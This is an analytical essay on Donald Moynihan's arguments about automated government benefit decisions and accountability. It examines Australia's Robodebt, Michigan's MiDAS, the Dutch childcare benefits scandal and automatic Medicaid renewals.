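# Donald Moynihan on automated government decisions and accountability

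## What does Moynihan argue about automated government decisions?

Donald Moynihan, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan's Ford School since 2024, studies the burdens people face in dealing with their government. Much of his work is with Pamela Herd. In *Administrative Burden*, Herd and Moynihan (2018) treat paperwork as "policymaking by other means", since a government can make a benefit hard to claim without openly cutting it. Moynihan has set out his views on automation in his newsletter, *Can We Still Govern?*, which also publishes guest writers whose views may differ from his.

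An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or sets by default, from data. Governments use such systems to work out who gets a benefit, how much they get, and who owes money back. Moynihan thinks these systems can help people and can also do them great harm, and his argument is about what determines which happens.

### Burdens, due process and digital defaults

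In the Niskanen Center's *How administrative burdens undermine public programs* (2023), Moynihan and Herd divide the administrative burden of claiming a benefit into learning, compliance and psychological costs. A waiter who loses half his shifts and claims help with the rent has to find out that the benefit exists, collect payslips and fill in a form, and live with the worry that he will lose his home if he makes a mistake. These costs are hard to measure. In The Regulatory Review's *Identifying and Reducing Burdens in Administrative Processes* (2024), Herd, Moynihan and Widman doubt that any single number is enough, and want agencies to combine counts of time spent with claimants' reports of the experience.

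Suppose the agency's computer compares the waiter's claim with tax records and calculates that he earned too much. If his payment stops on the first of the month unless he objects, the stop is a digital default, the outcome the system applies unless someone acts to change it. Due process is his right to learn of the decision and the reasons for it, and to contest it fairly.

In *Robodebt*, a newsletter post about a failed Australian scheme for recovering welfare debts, Moynihan defines automation as "the use of data to create digital defaults for decisions". This covers both AI and a few lines of code that compare two databases, as long as the system sets what happens to a person who does nothing. A crude formula that creates a debt therefore counts as automation, but a chatbot that drafts emails for a civil servant does not.

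Defaults can also help people. Moynihan supports automatic renewal of Medicaid, the US health program for people on low incomes, so that they stay covered by default.

### How automation goes wrong

Moynihan begins by arguing that automation attracts politicians partly because it lets them save money by not relying on public employees. Some, he writes, hope to shrink public services on the "hazy notion that automation will pick up the slack". This claim about their motives is fairly safe where a government has set a savings target, as Australia's had. He grants that politicians also like the prospect of fewer hassles and wider access, so the wish to save money won't explain every system.

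The outcome for the citizen depends on the default. Normally, whoever claims a debt has to prove it. A punitive default reverses this. When the agency's data imply an overpayment, the system sends the waiter a notice and treats silence as agreement. To avoid the debt, he must prove that he owes nothing. He may need payslips from a job he left years ago, and he may not know how the program calculated the amount.

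If silence counts as consent, the burden of proof moves to the citizen by definition. How often people who owe nothing are held liable by default is an empirical question, and depends on the quality of the data and on how many notices reach the right address. Whether the state may ask this of people at all is a value judgment. Moynihan argues that governments should not put "impossible" burdens of proof on citizens. His wording still allows burdens that people can meet, such as asking a new claimant for recent payslips.

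Someone has to notice an automated system's errors. A caseworker who sees the same odd result five times in a week can tell a supervisor. Moynihan calls this kind of reporting a feedback loop, and he says feedback can also come from clients, advocates and the media. Removing staff eliminates one of these sources. He thinks the temptation to do without human feedback is stronger in automated systems, because saving on staff was part of their appeal.

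This too is an empirical claim, but it combines two different failures, losing staff and ignoring the staff who remain. By Moynihan's own account, Robodebt suffered at least as much from the second, because employees raised the alarm and their leaders dismissed it. Politics may do as much damage here as automation does. In a podcast interview that the Ford School of Public Policy's *Trump's second term* (2026) summarizes, Moynihan said that politicized governments make worse decisions partly because officials don't want to share bad news with their political superiors. That problem would be just as serious without automation.

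Moynihan argues that a system without correction cannot adapt gradually, and that its errors build up until it collapses, badly harming the government and the people it wrongly pursued. This is the boldest part of his argument, and I would not expect anyone to find such a collapse in a system that fails quietly.

It draws on systems that collapsed, so its sample would not include a program that wrongly refuses a few hundred people a year and never makes the news.

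Research on US unemployment insurance suggests a narrower version of the claim. According to the Digital Government Hub's *Complexity, errors, and administrative burdens*, automation improved accuracy in simpler programs but could increase errors in more complex ones. If so, the risk depends on how complex the rules and the claimants' circumstances are. Automating decisions would be riskier for a waiter with changing shifts than for a pensioner with one steady income.

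This kind of evidence can't determine how many honest people a government may subject to wrongful demands to catch one cheat. Moynihan accepts fraud reduction as a legitimate aim, but he wants governments to balance it against access and due process, and to have credible measures of each.

### Clawback logic and the fraud argument

Moynihan uses the term clawback logic for a system that has lost this balance. He defines it as "the imperative to demand the return of resources" that the state believes it gave out wrongly. He describes it as an institutional logic, roughly an organization's shared sense of what its work is for. The state may be mistaken about the debt, yet it can still collect by cutting future benefits, taking a tax refund, garnishing wages or passing the case to private collectors.

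Automation reinforces this logic because each demand takes little work to make. Investigators' time limits how many weak cases an agency can pursue, but data matching removes that limit.

The logic of clawing back benefits also blurs the line between overpayment and fraud. A commenter under Moynihan's post, writing about US food stamps, distinguishes agency errors, honest client errors and intentional violations, of which only the last are fraud. The commenter adds that federal law requires clients to repay the full overpayment even when the agency made the mistake.

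More broadly, Moynihan argues that officials often cite "fraud prevention" to justify burdens where there is little fraud and the checks achieve little. His main American example is Social Security, the federal pension and disability program. In March 2025 the agency announced that people could no longer use the phone for tasks that require an identity check, such as changing their bank details. Elon Musk, the public face of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, said at a rally that 40 percent of calls to the agency were fraudulent.

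Moynihan explains in *As Savings Disappear, Social Security is Also Under Threat* that the agency had instead reported that 40 percent of direct-deposit fraud came through phone calls. (Herd is probably a co-author, since the post refers to "our book" on burdens.) The phone fraud came to roughly $40 million, less than 0.003 percent of the $1.5 trillion in benefits.

Brookings' *DOGE is disrupting Social Security* (2025) puts fraud at 0.00625 percent of the annual budget. That figure may be too low, because it may cover only stolen deposits and leave out other fraud, such as hiding earnings to keep a disability benefit. If $40 million is 40 percent of direct-deposit fraud, then direct-deposit fraud totals about $100 million, which is close to the Brookings number.

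The administration backed down from the phone plan after public protest. It still added an anti-fraud check to benefit claims made by phone, and the results support Moynihan's argument. Nextgov/FCW's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (2025) reported that the check found two probable frauds in more than 110,000 claims and slowed the processing of retirement claims by 25 percent. The check may also have deterred fraud that the count misses, but there is no evidence in those figures that it deterred much.

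The case for automated checks is stronger than this episode suggests. Third Way, a center-left think tank, argues for stopping improper payments before they go out. The government then doesn't have to recover the money, and nobody gets a debt notice years later. A small error rate can also add up to a large sum. In his post, Moynihan puts Social Security's payment error rate at 0.3 percent after corrections, which would be about $4.5 billion a year on $1.5 trillion in payments. Other programs may have higher error rates, and a low fraud rate may be the result of earlier checks.

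Moynihan's posts offer a partial reply, which is that early checks also harm people. He cites a *Washington Post* report that Social Security moved identity checks earlier in the claims process without testing whether its servers could handle the rush, and that the login portal then went down. He also quotes a warning that preventing every possible fraud "often places an undue burden on legitimate users". Axios' *In DOGE effort to combat fraud, Social Security's core mission at stake* (2025) identifies the speaker as a former US Digital Service employee who had worked at Social Security. Moynihan also expects staff cuts to cause more improper payments. If he is right, a government worried about errors would do better to keep its staff.

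This doesn't show that a well-tested check with few false alarms would be a bad idea. But even a low rate of false alarms can affect many honest people. Suppose that 110,000 claims include two fraudulent ones, and that a check catches both but wrongly flags 1% of the honest claims. It will flag about 1,100 honest people. That may be tolerable if a flag means a call from a caseworker the next day. If a flag stops the payment until the person proves their innocence, the check brings back the punitive default at an earlier stage.

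Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, took the second approach to an extreme when he said the easiest way to find a fraudster is to stop payments and listen, because "whoever screams is the one stealing". This would count complaints against people, whereas Robodebt counted their silence against them. Moynihan answers that one older recipient in seven relies on Social Security for more than 90 percent of their income and would have to complain if payments stopped.

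### DOGE and AI

In 2025 the federal government cut staff while adopting AI. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk's DOGE is reportedly automating government tasks with an AI chatbot*, relayed a *Wired* report that DOGE was giving some federal workers a chatbot while it cut government jobs. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* describes a year in which the administration promoted AI for both public services and the military.

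In the Robodebt post, Moynihan warns against "using citizens as lab rats to adopt AI on a broad scale" before anyone has proven that it works. He says it is fine to be excited about AI, as long as governments keep humans in the loop. By that he means people in a position to warn that a whole system is failing, which is a different job from reviewing single decisions.

The post mentions DOGE only for its fraud statistics, which Moynihan calls fake, and does not examine any AI system that DOGE built. Robodebt used a fixed rule about income, so its lesson for AI is an analogy. The analogy works well for people who receive an unexplained debt notice, since they are in the same position whatever kind of software produced it. It is weaker for how errors are discovered. Somebody can eventually spot a fixed rule's mistake because it affects everyone in the same circumstances, but a trained model's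 mistakes may follow no pattern that a caseworker could identify.

The Social Security post is more concrete about DOGE, though it concerns older systems. It warns that "automated systems require maintenance or they will fail." Software developers had by then left the agency, and DOGE wanted to cut half of the remaining technology staff. DOGE had also cut the office that tracked waiting times, unanswered calls and customer satisfaction, which was a feedback loop in Moynihan's sense.

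In the same post, Moynihan describes how officials added living people, who they said were immigrants, to Social Security's file of the dead. Other agencies, employers and insurers rely on that file. He objects that a single political appointee could end someone's economic life "with no evidence or due process". Officials made these entries by hand, but an entry can work as a digital default in any other system that reads the file, and the person listed then has to prove that they are alive.

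His other criticism of DOGE is mostly about people's jobs. *DOGE's greatest threats to government productivity and civil service workers* (2025), from the Ford School of Public Policy, summarizes an *Atlantic* article in which he argued that the cuts would slow the government down and weaken its capacity for core tasks such as collecting revenue. That argument doesn't show what he thinks about AI. He did bring up AI in *The Atlantic* a year later, in an article on officials who govern with an eye to social media. His example was a White House image of an arrested woman, which someone had edited, presumably with generative AI, to show her weeping. He was criticizing propaganda, which has no bearing on how an agency decides a claim.

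## How did Robodebt go wrong, and what does Moynihan conclude from it?

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian government scheme that demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, using a calculation that could not prove they owed it. It is the main case behind Moynihan's argument. He wrote about it with Morten Hybschmann, Kathryn Gimborys, Scott Loudin and Will McClellan in an article for *Perspectives on Public Management and Governance* and in a teaching case. Only Moynihan signed the newsletter post, so its lessons for AI are his rather than the group's.

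A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later examined the scheme. Its *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) agrees with most of Moynihan's account, but a few details need correcting. For instance, he dates the scheme from 2016 to 2020, but staff were already raising debts this way by hand in 2015, which affects how far automation was to blame.

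### From tax records to debt collectors

The conservative coalition that won the 2013 election wanted to cut spending. In 2014, officials at the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, were under pressure to find savings and proposed going back through old tax records. The first budget package was expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, according to the royal commission's overview, most of which the law blog barnoldlaw reproduces in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Ministers later extended the scheme to more years. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) gives the total target as A$4.77 billion, the figure Moynihan uses.

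The department had found 866,857 mismatches across three financial years between what employers had told the tax office and what recipients had declared. Compliance officers used to review about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't resolve the mismatch, required the employer to provide more detailed pay information. At that rate, the backlog would have taken 43 years to clear.

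Robodebt replaced most of this work with a process meant to need hardly any staff. A computer compared the two sets of records, and a letter directed the recipient to a website to explain any mismatch. If they didn't reply, couldn't explain it, or agreed that the employer's figure was right, the system averaged that figure over the period the employer had given. It then recalculated their benefit and registered any apparent overpayment as a debt.

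Australian benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, so someone with no work in a fortnight got help in that fortnight. But employers gave the tax office only a total, and the dates they gave for it could span the whole financial year.

In a simplified example, a waiter earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses his job and earns nothing for the next 13. While out of work, he receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for each dollar he earns above A$100. He declares everything correctly. His employer reports A$26,000 for the year without saying when he left.

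Averaging assigns him A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when he had no income. His benefit should then have been A$450 lower each fortnight (half of A$900), which adds up to a debt of A$5,850 over 13 fortnights. He actually owes nothing. The department also added a 10 percent penalty to Robodebt debts, which would bring his bill to A$6,435, almost all of the A$6,500 he had received.

A waiter who actually earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and hid it while claiming the same benefit for half the year, would owe exactly A$5,850. His tax record would show the same A$26,000. Because the annual total can't distinguish the two men, the mismatch was a good reason to ask a question but didn't prove a debt.

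Moynihan says the scheme's first faulty assumption was that people have stable incomes, which is reasonable for people on salaries but not for people whose hours change. Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the commission, points out on Austaxpolicy that averaging also fails for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. Its own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 percent of averaged debts differed from the manually calculated amount, according to the Attorney-General's Department. That figure doesn't show how large the errors were.

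The second faulty assumption was that people who did not reply had accepted the debt. In the 2015 pilots, about 60 percent of recipients did not respond. The department was writing to people at addresses that could be years out of date, or through online accounts they had stopped checking, though some recipients may have been avoiding a real debt. According to the overview on barnoldlaw, by late January 2017, 76 percent of the people subject to the online system had debts based on averaging, 99,404 people in all.

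Replying to the letters was also hard. Officials left off the compliance division's phone number to push people online. They asked about wages from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had since gone out of business.

Even people who reached the website could unknowingly admit to being overpaid. Moynihan describes a long page of legalistic text with a "Next" button at the bottom, which many clicked to find out how to contest the claim. Text at the end of the page explained that clicking meant admitting the overpayment and agreeing to a repayment plan.

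According to the commission's overview, people confirmed their employer's name and total earnings, which were often correct, without any warning that the department would use this answer to average their income. In Moynihan's account, there was a warning, but people missed it. The two accounts may describe different screens, but in both, someone could create a false debt by confirming correct information.

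The department then deducted money from current benefits, took tax refunds, or passed the debt to private collectors, who earned commission on what they recovered. Some people first heard of their debt from a collector. The debt notices that people did receive did not explain how the debt was calculated.

Robodebt did not require AI. The New Daily (2023) reported that Elea Wurth, a Deloitte partner who studied the technology for the commission, found only a "relatively basic" automated system.

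### The harm

After the government gave up averaging, it refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. Moynihan writes that nearly 381,000 people either received compensation or had their debts cancelled. The commission's overview uses that number for people who received refunds, so it may exclude those who had not yet paid anything. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the Labor government that replaced the coalition, refers to more than 500,000 victims.

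None of these figures is the number of people who owed nothing, because the government refunded debts based even partly on averaging, and some of those people had probably received too much.

Moynihan writes that people took out loans, ran up their credit cards or sold their cars to pay. He links at least two suicides to the scheme. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide, and it knew of a third death that appeared to have resulted from one of the letters. It was confident there were others, but accepted that nobody could count them reliably. A suicide rarely has a single cause, but the Attorney-General's Department notes that by July 2017 the responsible minister knew of two deaths in which relatives had named the scheme as a factor, and he did not order a comprehensive review.

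Staff suffered as well. Moynihan quotes a caseworker who spoke of "doing myself damage" by continuing to enforce a system that injured people every day. The commission heard similar evidence from other employees, though it cautioned that their experience might not be typical.

The scheme also lost money. It saved an estimated A$406 million and cost A$971 million, so taxpayers ended up about A$565 million worse off.

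### Why the warnings failed

Most of the warnings about Robodebt did reach people with the power to act, who found ways around them.

In late 2014, before the scheme existed, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that averaging might not be consistent with that law. The brief that the social services minister signed in February 2015 mentioned a need for legislation. Within two weeks, officials had drafted a cabinet proposal in which they did not mention averaging, said that no legislation was needed, and promised that the department would not change how it calculated payments. Cabinet approved the scheme on that basis.

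Officials did not resolve other doubts in time. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, describes an assistant director at Human Services who was uneasy that nobody had tested the idea with policy, legal or outside experts. A director shared the concern but felt under pressure to push the proposal forward. When the pilots showed that few people replied, officials drafted a brief for the head of the department but did not send it.

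Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw that the process lacked information a proper investigation needed. In early 2016 she raised this with her supervisor and a help desk, and then with more senior managers. In January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department, who emailed staff the same day and falsely assured them that the department had not changed how it assessed income.

Advocates had no more success. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare groups, wrote to the minister in December 2016 about averaging, the penalty and the difficulty of finding old payslips. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the minister dealt with some of the practical complaints but did not change averaging or the reversed burden of proof. The government also used the media to attack its critics, singling out recipients who had complained, which is unlikely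 to have encouraged others to come forward.

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. The department didn't appeal. After such rulings, it corrected the individual case and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients had little chance of learning that the argument had worked. An appeal system like this can have almost no effect on a mass program, even if it treats everyone who appeals fairly.

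The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, ended up helping ministers defend the scheme. Social Services first withheld its 2014 legal advice from him, then supplied it along with a false explanation that Human Services had since adjusted the process. His report of April 2017 criticized many technical faults but concluded that the debts were accurate on the information available. Ministers went on citing the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. In 2019 a new Ombudsman drafted a section on legality but removed it after Human Services objected. Two Senate inquiries did not stop the scheme either.

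In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft opinion that the law did not permit this kind of averaging. The department paid the bill and never had the opinion finalized.

The threat of a court ruling finally stopped Robodebt. A recipient named Masterton sued in February 2019, and Human Services recalculated her debt as nil, hoping to end the case. Deanna Amato sued in June. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that averaged data alone could not establish a debt, and in November the government announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone. The scheme closed on June 30, 2020.

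Moynihan writes that a federal court "ruled the policy unlawful", which is roughly right. The court made its declaration as part of a settlement with Amato, so the government never had to defend averaging at a full hearing.

Staff, advocates and tribunal members all reported Robodebt's fault, which supports Moynihan's view that listening would have prevented the disaster. But a feedback loop has limits, because the people who received these reports could shelve them. A Federal Court judgment would have been public and binding, which is presumably why the department tried so hard to avoid one.

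### Was automation the cause?

Moynihan presents Robodebt as a failure of automation, but UNSW Allens Hub (2023) argued in a submission to the commission that the case shows the dangers of badly designed automation, not of automation itself. The University of Adelaide's *A failure of artificial intelligence* (2021) blames officials who misread the law and chased revenue, then had computers operate outside the legal framework.

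The best evidence for this view is that the unlawful averaging rule stayed in use even when people did more of the work. From July 2015, more than a year before the online system fully launched, staff ran a manual version that relied on the same tax data when nobody replied. The Attorney-General's Department notes that this alone dramatically increased the use of averaging. In early 2017, after bad publicity, the minister required a manual step before the system could average anyone's income. Roughly 52 to 66 percent of debt calculations still used averaging in the three financial years from mid-2017.

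Averaging was in use before Robodebt, as ministers and officials kept insisting, but compliance officers had seldom used it, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was regular. The law allowed that use but did not allow averaging to replace evidence.

Automation most obviously increased the volume of reviews. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files its officers had once reviewed in a year. The online system also removed the officer who might have called the waiter's employer and found out when he left. Cabinet probably would not have approved hundreds of thousands of reviews if it had not expected most to be handled without staff. The commission called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm".

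Illegality also explains only part of what went wrong. If parliament had changed the law to permit averaging, the first waiter would still have received a bill for A$5,850 because of income he never had, and he would have lost his best argument against it. Unlike an objection based only on the existing law, Moynihan's objection to punitive defaults covers this case.

A political explanation fits the scheme's long survival better than a technical one. Shah, in *Australia's Robodebt scheme*, blames a political culture that scapegoated welfare recipients, which is close to Moynihan's idea of clawback logic. Power to Persuade's *Efficiency isn't enough* points instead to decades of management reform that taught public servants to prize efficiency. When the website failed, the government brought in many temporary staff to take calls. Much of the promised saving on labor had gone, but ministers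 by then had a policy to defend, and the government kept the scheme going.

Law and politics therefore explain why the government demanded false debts and persisted in doing so, while automation explains much of the scale and speed. Moynihan could reply that the manual version also counts as automation under his definition, since data determined the default and staff merely applied it. That is a fair reading, but it means he is really objecting to the default rather than the computer.

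Moynihan drew up lessons from Robodebt with graduate students to whom he had taught the case. The first is to establish a legal basis for the project. He also recommends a pilot or, failing that, a rigorous early assessment and a willingness to adjust. Robodebt's pilots showed that most people would not reply, but those running the scheme were unwilling to adjust it.

Moynihan's most demanding lesson is that automatic decisions to impose a loss should trigger a second review and come with a clear way to appeal. For the waiter, a useful review would mean someone obtaining his pay records before any debt existed. Compliance officers did something close to this before 2015, when they handled 20,000 files a year. Applied seriously, the rule would have eliminated most of the projected savings, and Robodebt might never have reached cabinet.

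Moynihan expects politicians to care about this because, he argues, they underestimate the political risk of automation failure. Robodebt did become a burden for the coalition, which still stayed in office until 2022, more than five years after the first wave of bad press. A minister deciding in early 2017 whether to admit the mistake could reasonably have guessed that someone else would be in the job when the political consequences came.

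## Do other automated benefit systems bear out his argument?

Moynihan drew much of his argument from Robodebt, so it has to be tested on other systems. Michigan's unemployment fraud software and the Dutch childcare benefits system ended in similar scandals. Automatic Medicaid renewal is the kind of automation he supports, and he has helped measure its effects.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), a $47 million computer system, in October 2013. It often comes up in arguments about AI. *DOGE Plan to Push AI Across the US Federal Government* (Green, 2025) cites it as a warning against automating the work of federal staff, and *Technology and Public Law* (Ng, 2025) calls it an AI system and discusses it alongside Robodebt.

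MiDAS ran on fixed "logic trees" that the agency had written and a contractor had coded. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling in a claimants' lawsuit, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

MiDAS compared employers' records with what claimants had told the agency. When the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, which she had 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper. If no answer arrived in time, the software recorded a finding of intentional fraud. It had no means of determining intent, and some multiple-choice answers also produced that finding, even when the claimant said she had not meant to mislead anyone.

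An older version of the questionnaire included the facts behind the suspicion and a warning that not responding would lead to a fraud finding. The agency removed both from the new version.

A claimant then had 30 days to appeal before the agency started collecting from her tax refunds and wages. It demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, was told to pay $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties after she missed a questionnaire in her online account. She admitted she had been deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits. Deleting them was careless, but it's hard to see how it could be evidence of fraud.

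Many of the initial suspicions were weak. In Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020), one of the claimants' lawyers said that the agency had programmed MiDAS to assume the employer was right in any dispute. Carmelita Colvin's employer reported that she had quit her cleaning job, which would have made her ineligible. At a hearing years later, the employer acknowledged relying on second-hand accounts from two other workers. By then a sheriff's office had turned Colvin down for a job because of the fraud charge.

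MiDAS also averaged income, as Robodebt did, but over a quarter instead of a year. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before losing his job in February. The agency divided that by the 13 weeks of the quarter and accused him of earning $723.62 a week while he was claiming benefits.

Other findings came from lost records. The *Detroit Free Press*, in an article that Government Technology republished as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, found signs that some data had not survived the move from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe. MiDAS also couldn't read some documents that claimants had faxed. People could therefore lose their cases even after supplying the required proof, because MiDAS couldn't access it.

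### What the 93 percent error rate covers

MiDAS is best known for being wrong 93 percent of the time. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) was an early report of the figure, and Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts behind it. MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The agency, working with the US Department of Labor, reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965.

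Later writers have often applied this number too broadly or misattributed it. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* applies it to more than 60,000 fraud findings. Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) attributes it to the state's Auditor General, who produced a different statistic. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the auditor found that the fraud finding was upheld in only 8 percent of appeals.

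The agency's full review is a better source. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 findings that had not gone to appeal. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of these, and the agency reversed 85 percent of them. If the earlier batch is part of that total, the reversal rate for the other computer-only cases was about 74 percent, which is still very high but lower than in the first batch.

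Some people still owed money after a reversal. The agency, which had an obvious interest in saying so, said that in most reversed cases people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. Even if that was true, the agency should have billed them only for the overpayment, without adding a penalty of up to four times that amount or a record of dishonesty.

In the other 22,589 cases an investigator had also been involved, and the agency reversed 44 percent. Human review probably helped, but the two rates can't show by how much, since the agency may have sent investigators a different kind of case. The results were still strikingly bad with people involved. Part of the explanation is that staff used the same logic trees as the computer, and an investigator who has to follow a bad rule will reach many of the same wrong answers. Partway through the review of these cases,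 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72 percent of the reversals so far to quarterly averaging.

The Michigan cases bear on what Moynihan means by a human in the loop. People reviewed individual decisions in more than a third of them, but the state lacked people who could say that the rule was wrong and get it changed.

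### Staff cuts and ignored warnings

MiDAS seems to fit Moynihan's claim that governments automate to do without employees. Bridge Michigan reports that the agency laid off 400 people, a third of its workforce, a year before the launch. Green says automating their work was one of the goals.

Wyant (2012), in *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency set to layoff 432 employees*, relayed a different explanation at the time. It came from a *Detroit News* report that falling unemployment had reduced the agency's need for extra staff, whose jobs depended on federal money. Both motives could have played a part, since the state was already planning the new system. But the agency was already answering fewer than 10 percent of customer service calls in August 2012, more than a year before MiDAS went live, so automation didn't break that feedback loop, though it did create thousands of new reasons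 to call. The auditor later found that about 90 percent of calls went unanswered in one month of 2014.

The clearest support for Moynihan is the advice of CSG Government Solutions, a consultant that helped manage the project. It urged the agency to reverse a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered such findings too punitive on claimants. The staff may have been too lenient, but they may also have known that most mistakes on a complicated form are honest, as the later review found. CSG did recommend that an examiner check each decision the system proposed, but the agency skipped that safeguard in most cases.

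By the spring of 2014, appeal judges were pointing out faults in MiDAS. That April, one judge blamed a "glitch" in the system and threw out a fraud finding against a landscaping worker who had correctly reported quitting his job. The agency let MiDAS keep deciding cases on its own for another 15 months. In a complaint summarized in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan), the claimants also alleged that officials took some judges off fraud cases after those judges raised concerns.

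As in Australia, people who lost their appeals or never appealed did not benefit when others won. Lawyers worked out the pattern by comparing hundreds of clients' cases. Kohl quotes the system's vendor as saying that officials thought of switching it off only once the story was big enough in the newspapers.

Money may explain some of the delay. Michigan's fund for penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and legislators took $10 million of it to help balance the budget. Robodebt lost money overall, but MiDAS brought in a great deal before the refunds began, which made the case for clawing back benefits harder to resist.

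### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Moynihan calls the Dutch childcare benefits scandal a parallel to Robodebt. The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance in advance, then wrongly pursued tens of thousands of them for repayment, many as suspected fraudsters. A summary of Ossewaarde (2026), in *How Government and AI Cannot Be Allied*, attributes the false accusations to an AI fraud detection tool, which overstates the software's role.

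The tool was a risk-scoring model, which the authority began using in 2013. It was trained on past cases to identify applications likely to contain errors, and its inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later ruled this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. A high score sent the application to an official for a manual check rather than creating a debt, but the official could not see what had raised the score.

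The ruinous sums came from a repayment rule. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and a parent who couldn't prove she had paid her full share could lose the allowance for the whole year. Someone who had received €10,000 and was €200 short on her own contribution could owe all €10,000. The rule would have been just as harsh if the authority had selected parents at random. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this reading of the law until October 2019.

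Officials' own choices did further damage. They stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used a childminding agency under suspicion, without establishing what each parent had done. They asked for more documents without saying which were missing. They also refused payment plans to parents they had labelled, often on thin evidence, as acting with intent or gross negligence.

Dutch parents, like the people pursued under Robodebt, bore the burden of proof and had to disprove a debt with old paperwork. Officials also ignored warnings in both cases. In 2017 an in-house lawyer advised that the Dutch authority had acted wrongly and should compensate a group of parents, and the national ombudsman criticized their treatment the same year. Managers set the lawyer's advice aside. It took the parents' own lawyer, journalists and a few persistent members of parliament to make the matter public.

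The Dutch case resembles Robodebt much less in its use of automation. Robodebt's software calculated false debts, whereas the Dutch model chose whom to investigate and people did the rest, so a lack of human involvement does not explain what happened. The case therefore supports Moynihan on punitive defaults and clawback logic, but gives little support to the idea that such systems are dangerous because they remove staff.

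It does show a danger that Robodebt could not have shown. A model that learns from past investigations can direct scrutiny at one group, and a parent asked for documents cannot know that her nationality helped prompt the request.

### Automatic Medicaid renewals

People on Medicaid normally have to show each year that they still qualify. The federal government paused this requirement during the pandemic, and states resumed it in April 2023. By September 2024, about 31 percent of nearly 81 million enrollees had lost coverage, according to *Health Characteristics of Adults Unable to Complete Medicaid Renewal*. Nearly 70 percent of those losses were procedural, meaning the person had not completed the paperwork. No one had determined whether these people were eligible, so nobody knows how many still were.

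In an ex parte renewal, the state checks data it already holds, such as wage records or a food-aid file. If the data confirm that the person qualifies, coverage continues with no form to complete. Moynihan and Herd argued for this approach in *Slate*, and Moynihan excerpted their article in *Using automatic renewals to reduce Medicaid coverage loss*.

Federal law already required states to try it for everyone. Farrell writes in *Lessons from Pandemic Medicaid Automation for Work Requirements*, a guest post in Moynihan's newsletter, that in July 2023 Oregon renewed 86 percent of people this way and Pennsylvania less than 5 percent. Farrell was on a six-person team from the US Digital Service, a federal technology unit, that travelled to eight states to find out why.

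The team went through each state's rules as programmers had coded them and found some crude errors. One calculation multiplied quarterly income by 12 instead of 4, which made a person's annual income look three times as high as it was. Another rule denied coverage to children because their parents were ineligible. The team also asked caseworkers which errors they kept having to override by hand, then pressed the software vendors for fixes in time for the next month's renewals. This is almost exactly the kind of feedback loop Moynihan recommends.

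Herd, Giannella, Barofsky, Farrell and Moynihan evaluated the work in *Health Affairs* in November 2025. Using the monthly figures that states had to report between March 2023 and March 2024, they compared California, New York, South Carolina and Wisconsin with other states, allowing for differences in policies and trends. Ex parte renewals rose by 21.6 percentage points more than they otherwise would have. Overall renewals rose by 7.7 points and procedural denials fell by 8.3, according to the Ford School's 2025 summary, *Automatic Medicaid renewals increase coverage, reduce procedural denials, and administrative burden*.

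Automatic renewals grew almost three times as much as total renewals, so most of the people the change affected would probably have filled in the form and kept their coverage anyway. The change spared them some administrative burden. The rest, perhaps one in three, kept health insurance they would otherwise have lost.

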